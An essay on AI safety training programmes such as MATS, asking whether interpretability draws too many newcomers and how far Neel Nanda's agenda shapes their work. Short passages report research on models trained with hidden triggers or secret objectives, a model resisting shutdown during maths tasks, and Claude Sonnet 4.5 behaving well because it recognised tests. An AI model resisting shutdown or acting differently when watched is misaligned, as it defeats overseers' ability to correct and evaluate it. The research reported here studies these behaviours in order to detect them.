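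Segerie reviewed the post around the end of 2024 and withdrew parts of it. Sparse autoencoders had worked much better than Segerie expected, and simple probes had detected models trained to misbehave on a hidden signal. Segerie also no longer thought publishing interpretability research was likely to speed up AI capabilities much. But Segerie still could not name a mechanistic interpretability technique that beat older methods at a practical task on a realistic model. Segerie welcomed the broader range of subjects at ARENA, MATS and ML4Good, but still wanted junior researchers to spread out more.

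The evidence since then is mixed. A few months later, Nanda's team found that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders, which weakened one of Segerie's main reasons for becoming more optimistic. But probes also read a model's activations, so the result is more a reason to prefer one kind of interpretability over another than a reason to doubt the whole field.

Interpretability has also had successes. Nanda cites competitions at Anthropic in which teams looked for a secret objective that researchers had trained into a model, and the winning teams had sparse autoencoders. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues extracted new strategic ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, which Segerie had thought very unlikely to work. Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the number of success stories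 was rising fast, although researchers still met with scepticism or dismissal.

### Good jobs and manageable projects

Interpretability's popularity is weak evidence of its value if people choose it for reasons unrelated to safety. The LessWrong post *a rocket interpretability analogy* compared the field to the American space programme, which received so much money partly because rockets that can reach the Moon resemble rockets that can reach an enemy's cities. On this view, AI companies favour interpretability because understanding a model's internals could help them build more powerful models. The post also criticised training programmes for preparing people for well-paid, prestigious jobs and treating those jobs as a sign that they were reducing risk.

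Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, suggested a different commercial motive. He thought companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported junior interpretability posts and MATS streams partly because they knew how to judge the work, and partly because they expected some of their hires to move into capabilities later. He argued that mechanistic interpretability prepares people for ordinary machine-learning engineering better than any other branch of alignment, so young researchers could enter it knowing they would be employable elsewhere.

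Another commenter found it plausible that newcomers wanted transferable skills. They did not think Google DeepMind funded Nanda's stream directly, and doubted that it supported the stream in order to recruit for capabilities. They were more willing to believe that Anthropic's interpretability team hired junior staff partly for that reason. Habryka conceded that Nanda seemed to have unusual freedom, but thought Google DeepMind would be less happy for staff to spend time mentoring if mainstream researchers did not respect the results.

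Neither of them had hiring data, but former scholars' careers offer a rough check. If Habryka were right about the companies, a noticeable number of scholars should have moved to capabilities work. Estimates of the share who did range from about 1% to 10%. Those figures cover all subjects and leave out many people, so they can't rule out Habryka's explanation, but they don't suggest that it describes most scholars.

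Another, simpler explanation came from a commenter who argued that interpretability offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, while much of the work that might matter more for very advanced AI offers neither. The commenter saw no need to suspect a hidden commercial influence, but thought the field was choosing problems because they were easy to work on. Several others said much the same, and the post's author agreed that this was a large part of the cause.

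This is the most convincing explanation for the programmes, because a ten-week project has to show results quickly. One reader of Segerie's post thought interpretability was almost the only thing junior researchers could productively work on, and that its puzzles would be useful for training even if the results were not. By 2024, however, scholars were doing plenty of work on evaluations and control, so interpretability was no longer the only option.

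### Whether MATS had other mentors to choose from

Ryan Kidd replied to the reader who thought MATS favoured projects with clear feedback. He said MATS mainly supported alignment research on current kinds of AI system and backed more speculative work as a hedge. But funders' preferences partly determined which mentors it supported, and he was looking for other funders so that MATS could support more speculative work.

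MATS worried that it might unintentionally steer the field by supporting too many mentors with the same style of research. It estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers, so one cohort of 60 was equivalent to 12% of them.

MATS had trouble finding any mentors in governance. It supported Ngo and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as mentors in winter 2022–23, but neither took scholars beyond the training phase. Before the 2024 cohorts, it contacted 25 researchers in governance, policy and national security, and seven more people expressed interest. Kidd thought that specialist governance fellowships were already using most of the available mentors, and that MATS's close association with alignment research might put others off.

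Akash, the commenter who worked on AI policy, still guessed that MATS gave too much weight to interpretability and too little to governance. He pointed to the ERA fellowship, which had set aside two thirds of its places for governance and related technical work.

The shortage explains why MATS had so little governance research, but it explains less well why 44% of the research was on interpretability. Most mentors that winter had room for more scholars, so MATS could have moved a few places from interpretability to other technical subjects without finding new mentors, though the mentors in those subjects might have used the places less well. By the following winter, many more people were applying to mentor, and MATS had much more freedom to choose.

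### What "too many" would mean

A field has too many people if moving one of them elsewhere would do more good. This depends on marginal value, the value one extra researcher adds. Marginal value usually falls as a field grows, because the people already there have taken the best problems.

A simple model shows how the right share depends on a judgement about the subject. Suppose AI safety consists of five subjects, and the research in each is worth a × √n, where n is the number of researchers and a is how promising the subject is. Four times as many researchers then produce only twice as much value. If interpretability is r times as promising as each of the other four, the total is highest when its share of researchers is

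r² / (r² + 4).

At that point, one more researcher would add the same amount in any of the five. The formula also works backwards, from a share to the judgement that would justify it:

| Interpretability's share | How promising it would have to be, compared with each other subject |
|---|---|
| 44%, as in winter 2023–24 | 1.8 times |
| 35%, as planned for summer 2024 | 1.5 times |
| 23%, as in winter 2024–25 | 1.1 times |

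Someone who considers interpretability twice as promising as any other subject would want it to have a 50% share, while someone who considers it half as promising would want about 6%. These numbers depend on the square root and the five subjects, which are arbitrary choices. Nobody in these debates estimated the marginal value of interpretability or its alternatives, so people could agree on the 44% figure and still disagree about whether it was too high.

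The best share of interpretability researchers for a programme to train can also differ from the best share for the field. If the ideal share for the field were 20% but 150 of its 500 researchers already worked on interpretability, programmes would have to train 250 people in other subjects to bring the share down to 20%. If only 50 of the 500 worked on interpretability, programmes should train more than 20% of their scholars in it until the field reached that share.

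By July 2025, Nanda had come to think that mechanistic interpretability was "probably too popular relative to other alignment research", according to the summary of his interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. He gave three reasons for its popularity: people find the idea of understanding alien minds romantic, newer safety subjects have worse teaching materials, and beginners need less computing power than in most machine learning. None of these has much to do with how far the subject reduces risk. His view carries some weight because he was recruiting for his own stream at the time.

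He still wanted more people to join. He thinks AI safety as a whole has far too few researchers, and that some people are much better suited to interpretability than to anything else. Both can be true even if too large a share of those researchers work on interpretability. A talented interpretability researcher who would be mediocre at policy should probably stay in interpretability, while someone equally good at both should consider policy.

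Nanda's expectations for the research have also changed. He once saw a small chance that it would be extremely important, because researchers might come to understand models completely, but he now sees a high chance that it will be moderately important, as one safeguard among several. This change could raise or lower the value of an extra researcher, depending on how likely complete understanding was and how much it would have been worth.

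His team has changed its work accordingly. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical safety problems, including many outside mechanistic interpretability. In one project, the team investigated why a model working on maths problems had resisted being shut down. The model's written reasoning showed that it was trying to finish the problems, and it stopped resisting when the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown was more important. They did not need to look at the model's activations, so a scholar who did the same project in an interpretability stream today would count towards interpretability's share without doing any interpretability.

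## Did one mentor's agenda shape what newcomers worked on?

Neel Nanda takes about eight new MATS scholars every six months, and many more people learn from his tutorials and tools. Too many newcomers to interpretability may have learned their problems, methods and standards of evidence from one person. If he misjudged a research direction, they would tend to make the same mistake, with few colleagues trained elsewhere to point it out.

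Nobody seems to have made this criticism at length in print, though it comes up in passing, usually as part of a complaint about interpretability as a whole. In late 2025, when Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained its move to more practical research, a long-standing critic of the field commented that the community should reflect on its "genius worship culture". The comment was about Chris Olah, Nanda's former colleague at Anthropic. MATS has raised a closer concern, that it could steer the field by supporting too many mentors with one style of research, but it did not single out any mentor.

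### How many newcomers learned from him

The Winter 2023–24 cohort is the best one for an estimate because MATS published the size of Nanda's stream and several measures of how much interpretability research the cohort did.

| Who counts | Taught by Nanda | Total | His share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scholars in the research phase | 10 | 63 | 16% |
| Interpretability scholars, at 44% of the cohort's research | 10 | 28 | 36% |
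| The same, at 52% of talks (any interpretability) | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| The same, at 37% of talks (mechanistic only) | 10 | 23 | 43% |
| The 28 scholars plus his 20 unsuccessful trainees | 30 | 48 | 63% |
| The same plus his 14 auditors | 44 | 62 | 71% |

The 36% figure assumes that all ten of Nanda's scholars worked on interpretability, and that 44% of the research corresponds to 44% of the people. The figures based on talks also assume one talk per scholar, which may be wrong because Nanda's scholars worked in pairs. The last two rows include people who had at most five weeks of training. No other stream kept a full training phase that winter, so Nanda's share rises steeply when trainees are included. He strongly influenced how people at MATS first learned the subject, but had less influence over the research they did there.

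MATS has since grown much faster than Nanda's stream. Ten scholars would have been 11% of the summer 2024 cohort, which MATS puts at about 90, and a year later he had eight out of 98 (8%). But his share of the interpretability scholars may not have fallen. He averaged about eight scholars a cohort over the four cohorts up to summer 2025. If he had eight in winter 2024–25, that was 44% of the 18 people with interpretability mentors. MATS had turned away most of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor, which made interpretability a smaller part of the programme but may have made it depend more on Nanda.

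His mentees make up a smaller share of the whole field. In July 2025 he told Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, that mechanistic interpretability had grown to a couple of hundred people. He had mentored about 50 people by then. Even if all of them had stayed, they would have made up about a quarter of the field, and some had clearly moved on.

### How his preferences reach people

Nanda influences what newcomers work on before he accepts any of them. In his 2025 call for applications, he gave a long list of suggested problems and said he would be more excited by work close to his own interests. He also said that those interests had changed, and that he was now fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering networks and held basic science to a higher bar. Applicants could choose any problem, and he welcomed surprises. But someone with at most 20 hours and strong competition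 has good reason to pick from the list, so even the people he rejects have often done a small project that fits his interests.

Nanda's earlier list, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and his tutorials reached people who never applied for mentorship, although he was not the only person writing tutorials. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* cites six works as the most accessible introductions in 2024. Olah wrote or led three, Nanda wrote two, and Sharkey led one.

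TransformerLens, the library he started, also influenced what newcomers studied, but more subtly. Beginners could patch a head in GPT-2 Small with a few lines of code, but most lacked the computing power to work on a very large model. Small models were therefore the obvious choice, whether or not anyone had argued that they were the right ones to study.

Co-authorship is easier to count. Neel Nanda's page on dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists 60 preprints from 2023 to 2025, including 32 from 2025. Arthur Conmy, his former scholar, co-wrote nine of those 32 and is the last author on two, usually the senior supervisor's place. Conmy's page on ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine-learning papers, also lists a 2025 workshop paper on using sparse autoencoders to remove knowledge from models. Conmy is its last author, and Nanda is not an author. Someone supervised by a former scholar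 may therefore learn much of Nanda's approach without working with him.

His change of mind seems to have influenced ARENA too, since its course moved from sparse autoencoders to "pragmatic interpretability" after Callum McDougall joined Nanda's team.

In a 2023 talk, Nanda recommended that newcomers train a small model on an algorithmic task, such as modular addition, and work out what it had learned. He called this a really good category of problems for people who had never done such research. Two years later he told Wiblin that some people were still interpreting small algorithmic tasks, and that he no longer thought this was very productive. He has marked at least one of his old reading lists as out of date and linked to a newer version, but a beginner could easily find the 2023 talk before learning that he had changed his mind.

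### Who taught something else

By the same estimate, 18 of the 28 interpretability scholars in winter 2023–24 had other mentors, and these mentors disagreed with Nanda about basic questions. Hoogland and Murfet, for example, wanted to understand how structure forms during training, which requires different mathematics and experiments from tracing a circuit in a finished model. Turner had been steering models by editing their activations since winter 2022–23. Nanda's scholars later took up this method, which Turner's stream had helped to develop. Three of the 2025 preprints with Nanda's name have "steering" in the title, and none of the earlier ones do.

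The author list of the review by Sharkey and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many leading researchers are closely connected to Nanda. He had 28 co-authors on it, and according to dblp he has written other papers with nine of them, including Sharkey, Conmy and Bloom. That is about a third, which is a lot for one person, but it leaves plenty of people who could tell him he was wrong, including Hoogland, Murfet, three people at Anthropic and David Bau, who runs a university lab.

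University groups also set their own questions. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, gave three goals for his lab. The first is to detect gaps between what a model represents internally and what it tells people, such as when it deceives them. The second is to help people understand more, for instance by teaching them things that only AI systems have discovered. The third is scientific, to learn what thinking, belief and meaning are.

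Bau considers the second goal the most important and thinks the field neglects it. Nanda's recent work is mostly closer to the first. Judging by title, only one of his 60 preprints seems close to the second. It is a 2025 position paper with Been Kim, who had also worked on the AlphaZero chess study.

### What his scholars studied before and after

According to his MATS stream page, Neel Nanda has been more pessimistic about ambitious mechanistic interpretability since mid-2024. He now does less basic science and more work on practical safety problems. If newcomers follow their mentor, the subjects of their papers should have changed soon afterwards.

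The table sorts the 60 preprints by the main subject of their titles.

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits, neurons and representations, and methods for studying them | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Sparse autoencoders and related methods | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| How models reason in text before answering | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Safety-relevant behaviour and the effects of fine-tuning | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| General reviews and position papers | 0 | 0 | 3 |
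| Total | 12 | 16 | 32 |

The share of papers about reasoning, safety or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) rose from 0% in 2023 to 13% in 2024 and 56% in 2025.

Sorting by title is crude. For instance, Ferrando and colleagues' paper on made-up answers is in the fourth row, although it uses sparse autoencoders throughout. The list also includes work by people who were never MATS scholars. Eight papers seem to come entirely from Google DeepMind staff, but leaving them out raises the 2025 share only from 56% to 59%.

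In the second half of 2024, after Nanda had begun to change his mind, four of the five preprints were still about sparse autoencoders. So were seven of the 11 from January to May 2025, but only one of the 21 from June to December. His team had made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, and most of the spring papers would have been started before then. Newcomers in his own stream seem to have followed his judgement closely, with a delay of the few months it takes to finish a project.

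Conference papers show the same change with a longer delay. ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel* lists two papers at the main ICLR conference in 2024, both on activation patching. It lists five for 2026, on subjects such as misalignment caused by fine-tuning. None of the five has "circuits" or "sparse autoencoders" in its title.

One of the five is about models that can tell when someone is testing them. Anthropic had already run into this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company's usual tests found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model recognised them as tests and behaved well. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports Nanda's new approach, cites this as a case where a simple tool revealed what more elaborate methods had missed.

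Scholars also influenced their mentor, and some of the people who might have copied Nanda's mistake supplied evidence that helped to correct it. Joshua Engels and others in Nanda's circle found that sparse autoencoders gave simple classifiers no consistent advantage, and Leask and Bussmann showed that autoencoders of different sizes find different features. Both results came out in February 2025, a month before Nanda's team changed its priorities.

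### Would the topics have changed anyway?

A mentor with no strong views would probably also have sent some scholars to study reasoning models and test recognition, because both topics were new and easy to make progress on. Nobody could have written the eight papers on reasoning in 2023, because models that reason at length before answering only became available in late 2024. Nanda's team also points out that before 2025 researchers had barely seen models recognise that they were being tested.

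Doubts about reverse-engineering also predated Nanda's change of approach. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a discussion from soon after the first sparse autoencoder results, one participant argued that existing work explained too little of what models do and was far from useful. When Nanda's team explained its change, it thanked several people for making the same points earlier. Another researcher commented that they had announced a similar move almost a year before. So Nanda was partly adopting arguments his critics had already made, and scholars could have heard those arguments from the critics.

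But other researchers had the same evidence and reached different conclusions. Sharkey also moved on from sparse autoencoders, but he turned to taking apart a network's weights, which is still an attempt to explain how the whole thing works. In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), researchers described training models to have simpler, more traceable computations. Bau, who had seen the arguments for practical work, replied with a defence of science that has no immediate use, and compared it to Galileo pointing a telescope at the sky when its obvious use was spotting ships. (A reader objected that Galileo was trying to settle a major question of his time. Bau agreed and edited the post.)

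Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, gave the most direct reply in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), arguing that full understanding is still worth pursuing. Gao gave two main reasons. Understanding how a model works helps researchers choose between several explanations of its behaviour, for example when it may be hiding its aims. And people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it will fail on a new kind of model. Gao also thought progress was faster than the pessimists believed. The circuit for two-name sentences in GPT-2 Small has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,600 channels in total. OpenAI could now explain roughly as complex behaviours with about six channels and neurons. However, it had trained new models specially to make this possible, so the comparison is not quite fair.

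A reader answered that no human could hold all the detail in a large model. The reader had once hoped that rougher explanations would be reliable enough, but had become less optimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer. Nanda's scholars had studied both in the copy suppression project. The project is a good example of how research on a small model can change people's minds about a large goal, even though it succeeded by its own standards.

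New models and new evidence therefore explain why his scholars stopped their 2023 work, but not as well why so many took up practical safety problems, when a scholar of Sharkey's might have moved on to parameter decomposition. Comparing the two streams' papers month by month, or including scholars whose mentors never changed their minds, would be a better test of the mentor's influence. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

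### What a shared agenda costs

Concentrating scholars on one agenda makes them more likely to all fail together, though it does not necessarily make the average project worse. Suppose every agenda has a 30% chance of being a dead end. However MATS divides 28 scholars among mentors, an average of 8.4 will work on a dead end. But ten scholars who share one agenda have a 30% chance of all failing, compared with about six in a million (0.3¹⁰) if they follow ten unrelated agendas.

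Nanda's scholars work on a range of questions. Ten people working in pairs can take on five different projects, and some of these will turn out well even if the overall aim is wrong. But the scholars share an opinion about what makes a question worth asking and which experiments would settle it.

Sparse autoencoders come closest to a shared error. Nanda's team later wrote that it had made significant tactical mistakes in 2024, spending much of the year improving how accurately autoencoders rebuilt activations without testing whether this helped with anything else. Half the preprints he co-authored that year were about the method. But Anthropic was also investing heavily in it, and Sharkey had worked on it before either of them, so a scholar who avoided Nanda's stream in 2024 could easily have ended up doing similar research.

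Having many people use one set of tools also made the error easier to find. Researchers could load the same autoencoders, run the same tests and compare results without first ruling out differences in software. The team decided to lower the method's priority about 17 months after Anthropic's first major paper on it. That seems fairly quick for a research field, but slow for a scholar who spent both the research phase and the extension on a method their mentor was about to give up.

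His standards have changed along with his topics. In 2022 and 2023, he told beginners that a small model was enough to start with, and much of his scholars' best-known early work was on GPT-2 Small. His team now says findings about such models may not carry over to the most advanced ones, which are very different, and it asks for a more convincing reason to study them. A project that would have made a strong application in 2023 might look like a poor choice now. Applicants who follow his advice closely are at little risk, since he publishes it, but someone who spent a year learning from the older material is more at risk.

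### Could the new agenda be the next mistake?

The practical approach relies on what Nanda's team calls proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a problem with future ones. For example, researchers might train a model to keep a secret and see whether others can extract it, in the hope that the same methods would later expose a dangerous one. The team advises trying simple methods first and giving a new idea about two weeks to show promise.

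*Balancing Rigor and Utility* warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it. The harder researchers work to do well on a proxy task, the more likely they are to find methods that suit the task and not the real problem. The paper suggests regularly asking how the two might differ. The danger is greater when one mentor helps choose the tasks for many newcomers, because a flaw in his choice would affect all their results.

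Another critic argued in 2026 that the approach gives researchers the extra work of studying a model's internals and then makes them compete with simpler methods that ignore those internals. Researchers would probably drop a project that taught people something about the model but performed worse than the simpler methods. The critic's example was a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers admit that it may describe things the activations do not contain. Such descriptions could help with monitoring, but nobody should treat them as explanations.

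Nanda's team had a partial answer to the critic's worry, because it accepts tests of understanding as proxy tasks. For example, a researcher can predict what will happen if they change part of the model, then check. Wang and colleagues could have defended much of their work on two-name sentences this way. The worry applies more to projects judged only on whether they beat a simple method, a comparison the team recommends for anyone who wants to contribute a new technique.

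Members of the team also disagreed about how much research should follow curiosity. The team's published position is that some of the field should do so, but that the typical interpretability researcher should become more practical. This advice is relative to what researchers do now, so it becomes less true as more people take it. Most writers can ignore this problem because few readers will take their advice, but Nanda selects and trains newcomers, so he has to consider how many of them will.

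MATS planned its advisory board partly to make its choice of mentors more accountable. But Nanda was one of the 12 advisers, so he could influence which other interpretability researchers got scholars to mentor.

Nanda himself told Wiblin that the field should be diverse in its approaches, and that he had become less confident that he could predict which ones would work. He did not think anyone was wrong to keep studying individual neurons.
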